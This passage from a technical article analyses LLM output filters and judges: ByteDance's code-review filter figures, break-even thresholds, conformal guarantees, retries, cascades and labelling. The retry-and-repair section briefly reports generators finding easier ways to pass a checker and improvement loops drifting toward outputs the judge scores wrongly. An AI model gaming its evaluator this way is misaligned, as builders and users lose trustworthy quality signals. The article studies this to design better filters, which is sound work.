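With 500 bad candidates, this filter is worthwhile if the harm from a bad output is more than an eighth of the benefit from a good one. With 50, the harm has to be about 2.4 times the benefit. If the harm and benefit are equal, the filter makes things worse overall when fewer than one in nine candidates is bad.

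The break-even rule gives the same answer. With the better generator, a candidate that the filter rejects still has a 70 percent chance of being good, so the tool should show it unless bad outputs are very harmful. A builder who switches to a better generator should therefore recalibrate the filter's scores and will probably need to loosen the filter, because the old threshold was set for a generator that produced more bad outputs.

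### ByteDance's filter

ByteDance's results with its code reviewer, BitsAI-CR, let us calculate these quantities for a real system. Its generator, RuleChecker, looks for breaches of 219 rules across five programming languages, from infinite loops to misspelled names. Sun and colleagues drew the rules from the company's automatic code checks and its human reviewers' comments. Before passing a code change to RuleChecker, the system splits it into pieces, expands each piece to include the surrounding function if that isn't too long, and marks every line as added, deleted or unchanged.

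The filter, ReviewFilter, reads each comment and outputs yes or no for whether the tool should keep it. Both parts are fine-tuned versions of the same ByteDance model, Doubao-Pro. The filter's training examples are mainly live comments that staff label daily, plus extra examples for rules that often produce wrong comments.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 1,397 pieces of production code, 767 with a known problem and 630 without. An LLM counted a comment as correct if it matched the known problem. The filter raised the comments' precision from 57.03 to 65.59 percent but lowered recall, the share of known problems the tool reported, from 45.50 to 39.77 percent.

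The counts can be calculated from those percentages. A recall of 45.50 percent means that 349 of the 767 problems received a correct comment. If those 349 were 57.03 percent of all comments, there were 612 comments, and 263 were wrong. After filtering, the same calculation gives 305 correct comments and 160 wrong ones, so the filter removed 103 of the 263 wrong comments and 44 of the 349 correct ones. Sun and colleagues also tested the filter on a weaker version of the generator, trained on randomly chosen human reviews instead of examples built around the rules.

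| | Main generator | Weaker generator |
|---|---|---|
| Precision without and with the filter | 57.03% → 65.59% | 16.83% → 30.92% |
| Recall without and with the filter | 45.50% → 39.77% | 31.55% → 22.29% |
| Correct comments | 349 → 305 | 242 → 171 |
| Wrong comments | 263 → 160 | 1,196 → 382 |
| Catch rate | 39% | 68% |
| Loss rate | 13% | 29% |

The filter offers a better trade-off with the weaker generator, despite a much higher loss rate of 29 percent. It removed more than eleven wrong comments for each correct one it lost, compared with about two for the main generator. Filtering the main generator's comments is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong comment does at least 43 percent as much harm as a correct one does good, while the threshold for the weaker generator is 9 percent.

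The catch rate also fell from 68 to 39 percent with the better generator, probably because the remaining errors were harder to spot. If that is typical, the example with 1,000 candidates overstates how well filters work, because it keeps the catch rate the same as the generator improves.

The filter did almost nothing for models that ByteDance had not fine-tuned. With the ordinary version of Doubao-Pro as the generator, precision rose from 7.65 to 7.70 percent, which means the filter removed about ten of some 1,250 wrong comments. It may have learned to recognise only the fine-tuned generator's mistakes. Another possible reason is that many of the comments were true but described something other than the known problem. The test would count these as wrong, but a filter trained against factual errors would rightly keep them. Either way, a builder can't assume that a filter trained for one generator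 will work for another.

The results by type of problem, converted to counts in the same way, show where the filter lost correct comments.

| Type of problem | Correct comments | Wrong comments |
|---|---|---|
| Code defects | 132 → 102 | 113 → 46 |
| Maintainability and readability | 179 → 166 | 129 → 95 |
| Security | 20 → 19 | 14 → 12 |
| Performance | 18 → 18 | 7 → 7 |

Thirty of the 44 lost comments were about code defects, such as logic errors and missing values, and these comments are usually the most valuable. The filter lost 23 percent of the correct comments about defects but only 7 percent of those about maintainability and readability. The opposite would be better for a tool meant mainly to find real bugs.

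Sun and colleagues give different totals in their text, reporting that the filter brought an improvement from 54.50 to 67.12 percent in one place and from 60 to 75 percent in another. The second pair probably comes from the live system, where precision peaked at 62.6 percent before the filter and 75 percent after it. The text does not explain the first pair, so the counts above rely on the table of results, whose percentages correspond to whole numbers of comments.

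### Three ways for the judge to answer

Sun and colleagues used a separate set of 400 comments to compare three formats for the filter's answer: only a yes or no, an explanation followed by a decision, and a decision followed by an explanation.

| Format | Precision | Recall | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 63.27% | 77.50% | 38.75% |
| Reasoning, then decision | 65.80% | 81.80% | 30.00% |
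| Decision, then reasoning | 77.09% | 69.00% | 55.25% |

ByteDance put the decision first and the reasoning after it. The filter needs only the first word at run time, so the explanation matters only in training, where it seems to have made the model's decisions more careful. Putting the reasoning first took far longer, which ruled it out for live use.

The figures for the reasoning-first format don't fit those for the other two. With the decision alone, the filter showed 245 comments, of which 155 were good. Those 155 were 77.5 percent of all the good comments, so there must have been 200 good comments in total. The figures for the format ByteDance chose also imply 200, but those for reasoning first imply about 225, although all three formats supposedly had the same 400 comments to judge. At least one number in the reasoning-first row must be wrong, so we can't tell from the table how much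 reasoning first helps.

The chosen format withheld 49 more bad comments and 17 more good ones than a bare decision did. This is worthwhile if a bad comment does more than about a third as much harm as a good one does good. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because this format is also much stricter, and a stricter filter usually has higher precision. ByteDance could have compared the formats more fairly by using the model's probability of "yes" and setting each format's threshold to withhold the same share of comments.

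Scores also seem to work better than yes/no answers in general. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 versions of a prompt for judging claims. Asking for a number consistently worked better than asking for true or false, and averaging five answers also helped. Asking the model to reason step by step did not reliably improve results.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

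Some builders would rather guarantee an error rate than estimate costs. They can set the threshold with conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that can provide such a guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts these methods to long answers, where a filter can delete doubtful claims and keep the rest.

The method needs a set of past answers in which people have marked every claim true or false, and a judge that scores each claim. For each past answer, the builder finds the highest score that any false claim received. Keeping only claims that score above this number would have made that answer entirely correct. Suppose nine past answers give these numbers, in order:

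0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.44, 0.58, 0.71, 0.93

To make at least 80 percent of future answers free of false claims, the builder takes the eighth number, 0.71, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The filter then deletes every claim that scores 0.71 or less. In general, with n past answers and an allowed failure rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which claim it is. If the new answer comes from the same source as the nine old ones, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the old score in position 8, so the filter deletes every false claim. This proof does not require good scores, but if the scores are poor, the filter has to delete more true claims to meet the guarantee.

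The formula requires at least 19 labelled answers for a 95 percent guarantee and at least 99 for a 99 percent guarantee. With fewer, the position it gives would be beyond the end of the list.

The main assumption is that old and new answers are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. A new generator, a new kind of user or a change in the questions can violate this assumption. The labels must also be correct, and if a model joins the claims that pass the filter back into prose, it must not add anything.

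Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average across possible calibration samples. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of correct answers averaged close to the target but varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A builder with a similar sample and an 80 percent target could easily end up with 70 percent of answers correct.

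The guarantee also counts an empty answer as correct. Suppose a filter with a 90 percent guarantee receives 100 answers, deletes everything in 80 of them and leaves a false claim in 10 of the other 20. It meets the guarantee, since 90 answers contain no false claims, but half of the 20 answers that users can read are wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers are not empty and how many of those are correct.

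### How much text survives

In Mohri and Hashimoto's original tests, only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. The method raised this to about 80 percent while keeping around half of the claims. In recent tests on other material, filtering removed a much larger share of the claims.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on existing sets of answers, mostly by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The basic method, like Mohri and Hashimoto's, uses one threshold for everything. The conditional method adjusts the threshold to features of the question and answer. The paper's own method, MACI, combines scores from three LLMs and sets a separate threshold for each group of questions. The table gives the share of claims each method kept.

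| Material and guarantee | Basic | Conditional | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers, 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical answers, 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical answers, 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies, 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies, 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies, 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

At a 95 percent target, even the best method deletes 70 percent of the medical claims and 87 percent of the biographical ones. The basic method deletes so much because a single false claim with a high score sets the threshold for its whole answer. MACI instead ranks the claims by score and multiplies the scores down the list, stopping when the product falls below the threshold. The product estimates the chance that all the claims kept so far are true, which is what the method guarantees at the target rate. If the scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91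 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. MACI also sometimes keeps one more claim at random, to avoid being stricter than the target requires.

According to *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), how much text survives filtering depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones and how common false claims are in the original answer. With a generator that makes fewer false claims, more text therefore survives.

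Weak scores seem to matter. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) scored claims by the generator's own uncertainty, using models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. With an 80 percent guarantee, the standard method removed about 82 percent of the correct claims and left an average of four or five claims per answer.

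They also found that a single threshold protects users much better on some topics than on others. For the Gemma 3 model, 88 percent of answers about films were free of false claims after filtering, but only 65 percent of answers about artworks were. The overall average met the 80 percent target, but a user who asked only about art would have received far less protection than the guarantee suggests. They therefore trained a small network to predict from the question how strict the filter needs to be, which brought every topic to between 78 and 82 percent. The filter still removed about as many correct claims as before.

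The guarantee can also fail when new questions differ from those used to set the threshold. Noh and colleagues set MACI's threshold on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. With an 80 percent target, only 65 to 77 percent of answers were free of false claims, depending on the group. Giving more weight to past questions that resembled the new ones raised this to between 75 and 84 percent, but doing so requires knowing what the new questions look like.

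Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in their test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of correct answers fell sharply below the target. Adding similar false claims to the labelled sample restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. The scores didn't differ enough to separate the new false claims from true ones, so a threshold high enough to remove the false claims also removed true ones.

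A small entailment model with 184 million parameters did the scoring with much less computation than gpt-oss-20b, a much larger LLM, and kept about as much useful content. The paper says the reduction in computation is over 100 times, but it is about 30 times by the paper's own estimates.

Deleting claims can also ruin an answer whose parts depend on each other. In a mathematical solution, removing one doubtful step may leave the remaining steps correct but useless. Emmenegger and colleagues avoid this by choosing among whole answers. Their system generates several, scores each claim assuming the earlier claims are correct, and multiplies the scores. It then picks at random from the answers whose product exceeds a calibrated threshold. It declines to answer if none qualifies, and has a small chance of declining even when some do. On biographies and mathematics problems, it tracked the same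 factuality targets as deletion while giving more useful answers, particularly where claims depended on each other. It needs more computation, since the generator writes several answers each time.

A review comment with one main claim has nothing to trim, so most of this procedure is unnecessary. A builder who can estimate B and C even roughly will probably do better with the break-even rule, because a guarantee of 90 or 95 percent doesn't reflect how many good outputs the filter must discard to meet it. Conformal methods make more sense when a contract or regulator fixes the acceptable error rate in advance.

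### Precision or recall

ByteDance, Uber and OpenAI all favoured precision in their code reviewers, mainly because people stop paying attention to a tool that often raises false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues accepted finding modestly fewer real bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Roy Choudhary and colleagues say that showing fewer, better comments led to wider use at Uber. The company aims for engineers to rate more than 75 percent of the comments as useful. Sun and colleagues add that wrong comments are especially damaging early on, because a new tool needs users' trust and feedback to improve.

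In the break-even rule, C includes the lost attention as well as the minutes spent dismissing a false alarm. The lost attention adds more to C for a tool that already makes many false alarms.

Sun and colleagues' other reason is weaker. They point out that measuring recall takes enormous effort, since many bugs appear only after months of use. That explains why a company would report precision, but it doesn't make missed bugs any less harmful. Uber's usefulness rating also leaves out missed bugs, because engineers can rate only the comments they see, so a filter that discards half of the real bugs could still score very well.

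OpenAI itself takes the opposite position when no person has to read the output. Trębacz and colleagues say the automatic checks used to train a code-writing model should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. A false alarm slightly distorts the training signal but doesn't try anyone's patience. They warn against using the same checker for both jobs, and train the checker for human readers separately.

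OpenAI has also made strictness adjustable. Its *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes CriticGPT, an early model for finding errors in code, whose search setting could be changed to report more real bugs but also more invented ones, or fewer of both. Trębacz and colleagues got a similar range from the later reviewer by changing its instructions, which could ask for only the most certain and critical problems or for as many findings as possible. They want teams to choose their own balance.

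Missing a real problem is often worse than raising a false alarm when the harm is serious and the check is quick. Only one in five of Meta's bug reports was right, which means four false alarms for every real bug. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, the reports break even when finding a real bug is worth 20 minutes. Some of the bugs were serious enough to be worth far more, and a filter set to 75 percent precision would probably have discarded some of those.

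The balance can differ within a single product. Suppose a clinic uses an assistant that both answers questions about drug doses and warns about possible allergies. A wrong dose could injure a patient, while withholding the answer only sends the doctor to a reference book. If the wrong answer costs 49 times what a right one is worth, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 98 percent likely to be right. For the allergy warning, the values are reversed. A correct warning could save a life and a false one takes a moment to check, so if the correct one is worth 49 times the cost of a false alarm, the assistant should show any warning with more than a 2 percent chance of being right. (If false warnings became so frequent that doctors stopped reading them, that threshold would have to rise.)

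Separate thresholds for different kinds of output, like Uber's, therefore make more sense than a general preference for precision or recall. ByteDance's figures suggest that it could benefit from them, because its filter was strictest on comments about code defects. Each threshold needs its own sample of labelled data, which limits how many are practical. ByteDance's test contained only 42 known security problems, and the generator found 20 of them, which is too few to set a reliable threshold for security comments, where a mistake could do the most harm.

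## Handling rejected outputs, cost and delay

After rejecting an output, a product can drop it silently, generate another, repair the faulty part, show the output with a warning, or pass the case to a person. The choice depends mainly on what the user would have left without that output.

In a list of optional suggestions, the natural choice is to drop the rejected ones, which requires no further model calls. A programmer who receives six code review comments instead of seven loses little and never learns that there was a seventh.

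When a customer asks about a refund, dropping a rejected answer leaves them with nothing, so the product has to generate another answer, repair the first or hand the customer over to a person. Showing the answer with a warning makes sense if the filter is often wrong and the user can check the doubtful point. Only about half of the cardiology check's flags were right, so blocking every flagged answer would withhold many sound ones. Showing a doctor the flagged claim next to the guideline passage would probably work better. The same warning would be of little use to patients, few of whom could tell whether the claim and the passage conflict.

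### Handing over to a person

DoorDash, the delivery company, uses a chatbot to answer its drivers' questions from help articles. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-tier filter that screens the chatbot's replies. The first tier slides a window along the relevant articles and measures how close each segment is in meaning to the drafted reply. A reply that closely matches an article passes. Otherwise, an LLM checks that the articles support the reply, that it fits the conversation and that it complies with company policy.

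The system can retry a failed reply, but the driver must wait for another draft and check. Since few replies fail, Jia and colleagues suggest sending some of these cases to human agents instead. NVIDIA's toolkit for such checks has a similar option that uses a trustworthiness score to determine whether a support reply needs a person.

Jia and colleagues report that the filter cut hallucinations by 90 percent and potentially severe compliance problems by 99 percent. They don't give the number of replies, explain how they counted, or say how many drivers ended up with a human agent. The first tier might also pass a reply that copies an article but changes "30 days" to "60 days", because the two texts are still very similar, and the LLM would then never check it.

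### Retrying until something passes

Each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the filter. Suppose users ask 200 questions, and the generator answers the 100 easier ones correctly 90 percent of the time and the 100 harder ones correctly 10 percent of the time. The filter catches 80 percent of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10 percent of right ones.

| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | No answer |
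|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Retry until one passes | 131 | 69 | 0 |

Retrying without limit adds 41 right answers and 49 wrong ones. Most answers to easy questions pass on the first attempt, so most retries are on hard questions, where nearly every new attempt is wrong and has a 20 percent chance of passing the screen. A second attempt adds about 20 right answers and 13 wrong ones, while a third adds about 7 right and 10 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, this product should stop after two attempts.

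Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programming problems. They filtered programs with a limited set of unit tests, then used a much larger set to determine which were correct. Even when they treated computation as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model, the best number could be zero if a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good. The models they tested are old, but the problem arises with any filter that sometimes passes wrong answers.

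These retries were independent. If the generator also receives the checker's objection, it can correct the mistake or find an easier way to pass the check. Suppose the objection is that nothing supports a 30-day refund period. The generator might look up the right period, leave the period out, or cite an article that mentions refunds but gives no period. A checker that isn't thorough would pass all three.

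*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how improvement loops drift towards outputs that the judge gets wrong, because scores are easiest to raise there. In *Review Arcade* (2026), an LLM edited research papers in response to an LLM's reviews and was told not to change the content in any profound way. After ten rounds, review scores had risen for 36 percent of the papers and fallen for 22 percent. Some of the edits may have made the papers clearer, so the increases may not all be due to gaming the reviewer.

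*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that one defence, having the judge solve the task before it reads the candidate answer, made results worse on a task the judge couldn't solve. In one run, the share of correct answers ended up equal to the judge's own score.

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, offer a statistical rule for when to accept an answer. The builder first records past retry loops and labels each candidate right or wrong. In a new loop, the method turns the checker's recent scores into a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 for wrong candidates. The builder then chooses an acceptable chance α of accepting a wrong answer and gives each attempt a share γ of it. The loop stops at the first answer whose evidence reaches

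1 / (αγ)

If α is 10 percent and is split equally across five attempts, the evidence for each attempt has to reach 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50. A number that averages at most 1 can reach 50 no more than 2 percent of the time, so the chance of reaching it in any of five attempts is at most 10 percent. A single attempt would need evidence of only 10, so allowing more retries requires a stricter standard for each. The guarantee holds however the generator adapts to the checker, but only if new loops come from the same source as the recorded ones. Hegazy and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and protein design, not on text.

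### Rewriting or repairing

Retries can also spoil the parts of an answer that were right. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) measured this on converting pictures of tables into HTML, a task with known answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version, scored it and listed its errors, then used the list to write a new version. Kim repeated this seven times for each table and compared every version with the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1.

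On 476 financial tables, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772. The final version was worse than the first for 41.6 percent of tables and better for 23.9 percent. On 272 tables from other kinds of document, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The overall decline came from the generator damaging good parts of the table as it rewrote them, not from the judge's objections. When Kim removed the objections from a run on 99 of the financial tables, leaving only a general instruction to improve the previous version, the average loss was the same. Telling the generator to preserve the structure made severe losses rarer but did not raise the average, and this protection became unreliable once Kim put the objections back.

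The judge also couldn't pick out the improved versions. The best version of each financial table scored 0.019 higher than the first on average, but the version the judge chose scored 0.006 lower, even when ties went to the earliest version. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) had more success by keeping a revision only if a judge preferred it to the previous one. The fifth answer then beat the second in 81 percent of comparisons, against 33 percent without the judge. Those comparisons measure overall preference, so they don't show that the revisions preserved the facts.

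When the filter can identify the faulty claim, changing only that claim and having ordinary code copy the rest is safer than rewriting the whole output. For example, replacing one digit in a wrong version number can't introduce errors elsewhere in the text. This doesn't work if later sentences depend on the mistake.

Few studies measure how often automatic repair succeeds. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) reports that the CHARM system resolved 91.3 percent of the errors it flagged. CHARM monitors a chain of model steps and intervenes before an early error spreads to later steps, which can also save the cost of running those steps on bad input. The figure comes from the developers' own test and excludes errors that CHARM didn't flag.

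### Cheap checks first

DoorDash filters its chatbot's outputs with a cascade of two checks. A cheap check runs on every output, and a more expensive one runs only on the outputs the first forwards. The company had tried a single, more sophisticated model, but it was too slow and used too many tokens.

If the second check reviews only what the first one flags, it can remove false alarms but can't catch bad candidates the first one missed. Suppose the first check flags 95 percent of bad candidates and 30 percent of good ones. The second confirms the flag on 90 percent of the bad candidates it receives and 10 percent of the good ones. Together they reject 85.5 percent of bad candidates (0.95 × 0.90) and 3 percent of good ones (0.30 × 0.10). The first check should therefore be set to miss as few bad candidates as possible, even if it flags more good ones.

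*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used this arrangement to study a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs offline on an Android device and answers from 87 guideline documents. Ren had three generators, each with three different prompts, answer 2,989 questions using the correct guideline passages. Lynx, a hallucination detector with 70 billion parameters, passed or failed every answer. GPT-5 then sorted the failed answers into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases. Ren counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations.

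This was an audit after the fact, and the assistant has no such filter when a nurse uses it. Ren puts Lynx's precision at 0.36 to 0.57, because it often flagged answers that were merely incomplete or that declined to help. The paper's counts imply a higher precision for most combinations of generator and prompt. For the combination Ren chose for the assistant, GPT-5 classified 99 flags as hallucinations and 33 as omissions or refusals, which would give a precision of 0.75, leaving out the unclear cases. The lower range may come from a separate validation sample.

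Those 99 hallucinations are 3.3 percent of the answers, but that figure excludes any that Lynx missed. Ren estimated the misses by having GPT-5 judge 50 of the answers Lynx had passed for each combination, which raised the estimated hallucination rate to 23.1 percent. Ren distrusts this number because GPT-5 counted sound medical detail as unsupported whenever it was absent from the three passages, so the true rate for the chosen combination remains uncertain. The combination that was most faithful by Lynx's count had an estimated rate of 96 percent once GPT-5's judgments were included, apparently because its answers were long.

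A live version could use GPT-5's categories to choose what to do next. A contradiction about a drug dose would justify withholding the answer, while an omission might only need an extra sentence.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

Another kind of cascade sends a case to the second judge when the first judge's confidence is low, whichever verdict it gave, so the second judge can correct some misses as well as false alarms. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no explanation. If the probability of JEV's verdict was below 0.9, the case went to GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model from OpenAI.

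If the first judge costs c₁ per check, the second costs c₂, and a share β of cases goes on to the second, the average cost is

c₁ + βc₂

The same formula gives the average delay. Li and colleagues measured a cost of $0.044 per 1,000 checks and a median delay of 0.15 seconds for JEV, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6. The table applies the formula to three of their tasks, treating the median delays as averages.

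| Set-up | Share passed on | Cost per 1,000 checks | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 0% | $0.04 | 0.15 s |
| Cascade, answers checked against evidence | 17% | $2.11 | 0.47 s |
| Cascade, hard reasoning and coding | 65% | $7.96 | 1.38 s |
| Cascade, two new sets of hard questions | 74% | $9.06 | 1.55 s |
| GPT-6 alone | 100% | $12.18 | 1.89 s |

(For the new questions, Li and colleagues set stricter thresholds than 0.9. On both hard tasks they also called JEV twice per case, which adds about four cents per 1,000.)

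For a product that checks a million answers a month against evidence, the formula gives a monthly cost of about $2,100 with the cascade, instead of $12,200. Li and colleagues found that this cascade actually cost 20 percent of GPT-6's fee, not the 17 percent that the formula gives, presumably because the cases passed on were longer or harder than average.

It is unclear whether the cascade is better than JEV alone on this task. JEV agreed with 87.3 percent of the labels, the cascade with about 88.2 percent and GPT-6 with 88.4 percent. The extra $2.07 per 1,000 checks buys about nine more correct verdicts, at roughly 23 cents each. That is cheap for medical answers but perhaps not for film recommendations. Some of the labels were wrong, and on 240 answers that people rechecked, JEV was 2.5 points behind GPT-6. On the hard reasoning and coding task, JEV alone was 14.6 points behind, so the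 second judge is much more valuable there.

Waits also vary much more than the average delay suggests. When the cascade sends 17 percent of cases to GPT-6, most users wait 0.15 seconds for the check, but the rest wait about two seconds, slightly longer than if GPT-6 had checked everything. In a live test on the new hard questions, most cases needed both judges, so the median delay was 1.87 seconds with the cascade, compared with 1.91 with GPT-6 alone.

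Three or more stages work the same way. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the general formula, which counts each stage's cost only for the share of cases that reach it. A good example is DoorDash's filter, though it screens chat messages between drivers and customers rather than AI output. According to Pereira's *SafeChat* (2025), a free service first cleared about 90 percent of messages, a cheap LLM cleared most of the rest, and only 0.2 percent reached the most precise LLM. After several months, DoorDash used some 10 million results to train its own first-stage model. That model now settles 99.8 percent of messages, usually in under 0.3 seconds, while flagged messages can take up to three seconds.

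### When a cascade is worthwhile

A cascade costs less than the strong judge alone if β is below 1 − c₁/c₂. JEV is cheap enough to save money by settling even one case in 200. A first judge at half the strong one's price would have to settle more than half the cases. The saving may still be too small to matter. At HalluJudge's price of about a cent per comment, for instance, a cascade would save Atlassian only a few hundred dollars a month.

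Delay matters less in code review than in a chat. ZenML's *AI-Orchestrated Code Review System at Scale* reports that Cloudflare's whole AI review takes a median of 3 minutes 39 seconds and costs $1.19 on average. At Uber, engineers wait nine hours for a first review, according to AI Engineer's *Building uReview* (2026). Two more seconds for a better judge would make no difference to them. A judge that writes out its reasoning can take much longer, though. In ByteDance's test, it took 31 seconds instead of 1.7.

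The type of fault also affects which judge to use. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared five cheap judges with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Cascades of cheap judges matched or beat GPT-6 Sol on two types of factual error and on claims that conflict with their source, at 1 to 3 percent of the cost. They scored 3.9 points lower on contradictions within an answer and 7.1 points lower on failures to follow instructions, so a stronger judge is still worth using for those checks.

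Judges with the same overall accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. GPT-6 Sol and the cheapest judge both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7 percent at detecting conflicts with the source. GPT-6 Sol caught 94 percent of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 29 percent of the good ones, while the cheapest judge caught 68.5 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent. The cheapest judge would suit a list of optional suggestions better, even if both cost the same.

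This kind of cascade depends on the first judge being unsure when it is wrong. GPT-6 Sol would be a poor first judge at any price, since it made 69 percent of its errors with at least 90 percent confidence. The second judge must also make different mistakes from the first. On the hard reasoning and coding task, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 items JEV got wrong. Both judges were wrong on the other 15, so no threshold could have corrected them.

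Choosing a check from surface features of the question seems to work less well than letting a first judge assess the answer. *HalluScan* (2026) predicted how risky each answer was from features such as its length and the presence of numbers, then sent 40 percent of cases to a free check. This cut the average cost by a factor of about 1.7, but AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634.

### Answers that appear word by word

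Many assistants display an answer as the model writes it. On a fast tablet, the Zanzibar assistant starts writing about a second after it finds its passages and finishes about 19 seconds after the question. If a filter had to approve the whole answer first, the nurse would look at an empty screen for all that time. But if the words appear immediately, she may read a wrong dose before the check begins.

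A compromise is to check and release one sentence at a time. The assistant spends about 16 seconds writing, so an eight-sentence answer takes two seconds per sentence. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* gives a delay of roughly 0.4 seconds for a common faithfulness check. With that delay, the first sentence would appear about five seconds after the question. The filter can check each later sentence while the model writes the next.

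When a filter releases an answer one sentence at a time, a sentence can mislead the user until the next one qualifies it, as when "give 10 mg" comes before "but never to a child under two". If the filter rejects the sixth sentence, the user has already read five that may depend on it. DoorDash has the same difficulty with phone calls, because it can block an abusive text message before delivery but can only end a call after someone has said something abusive. For drug doses and similar claims, holding back the whole answer is worth the wait. A travel assistant could reasonably stream its suggestions and correct them afterwards, provided the correction is easy to notice.

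Detecting errors while the model is still writing would avoid the choice, but the evidence is thin. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a detector that caught 66 to 88 percent of hallucinations on three sets of questions, typically within the first 8 to 28 of the model's 128 steps. Those rates allowed for false alarms on up to 30 percent of good answers, which is too many for most products. The model was also a diffusion language model, which fills in and revises words across the whole answer instead of writing from left to right, so the timing may not apply to ordinary assistants.

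### How many suggestions to show

Even when every suggestion passes the filter, a long list can put people off. Cloudflare's coordinating model combines the findings into a single comment, and the company counted 159,103 findings in about 131,000 reviews, an average of only 1.2 per review.

A fixed maximum is a crude way to keep the list of comments short. With a limit of five, a small change with one real problem may get four weak comments as well, while a large change with eight real problems loses three useful comments. Applying the threshold first removes the weak comments. For the large change, the product could show the five most serious comments and put the rest behind a link.

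The limit should also depend on who reads the comments. Uber's reviewer now serves both human engineers and AI agents that write code, and Will Bond of Uber points out that an agent will work through 100 minor comments that would exasperate a person. But agents need more accurate comments, because they tend to act on a wrong comment that an engineer could ignore, ask for another review and then undo the change.

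## Measuring whether the filter works

A filter's catch and loss rates depend partly on the outputs it withholds, so the product has to save those outputs for a builder to calculate the rates. GA technologies, a Japanese company, saves the comments withheld by Kleene, an AI reviewer that programmers run on their own code before asking colleagues to look at it. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, counted 13,287 candidate comments over 65 days. Kleene withheld 5,590 of them, or 42 percent.

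### Labelling a sample

The builder draws a random sample of outputs before filtering and has people label each one good or bad. The labellers shouldn't know which outputs the filter rejected, because that could sway them. At least two people should label the same outputs independently. If they can't agree on which ones are bad, their labels can't be used to judge the filter.

Raw agreement is misleading when most candidates are good. If two people each mark 22 percent of comments as bad at random, they will still agree on 66 percent of them (0.22² + 0.78²). Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, corrects for this:

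κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

HalluJudge's labellers agreed with kappas of 0.78 to 0.84. If each marked about 22 percent of the 143 comments as bad, they disagreed on roughly eight to eleven. Only 32 comments were bad in the final labels, so a third person's rulings on those disputes could noticeably change the measured catch rate.

Written definitions have to cover the cases that a yes/no label doesn't fit. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied free AI reviewers on GitHub and labelled whether programmers had dealt with each comment. They first discussed nine comments and found that some made no suggestion, or one as general as "test thoroughly", while others made several suggestions and the programmer might adopt only one. They settled on six labels, and two people using them reached kappas of 0.67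 to 0.76.

Agreement also varies by type of fault. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compares an LLM judge's labels for review comments with people's. Kappa was 0.88 for the type of comment and 0.85 for relevance, but only 0.64 for clarity. Most of the clarity labels that differed were one step apart on the scale, and a version of kappa that penalizes small differences less was 0.97. But a one-step difference still changes whether a comment passes the filter if the threshold falls between those two steps.

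Sometimes the disagreement arises because the output itself is unclear. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) used two independently written sets of tests to check whether a programmer had fixed the problem described in a comment. The results matched 92.8 percent of the time. The differences were concentrated on three of the twelve comments, which didn't make clear what the reviewer wanted, such as whether a valid email domain may end in a dot. More careful labelling would not settle such cases, and a builder might reasonably count those comments as vague.

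### How much 32 bad outputs can show

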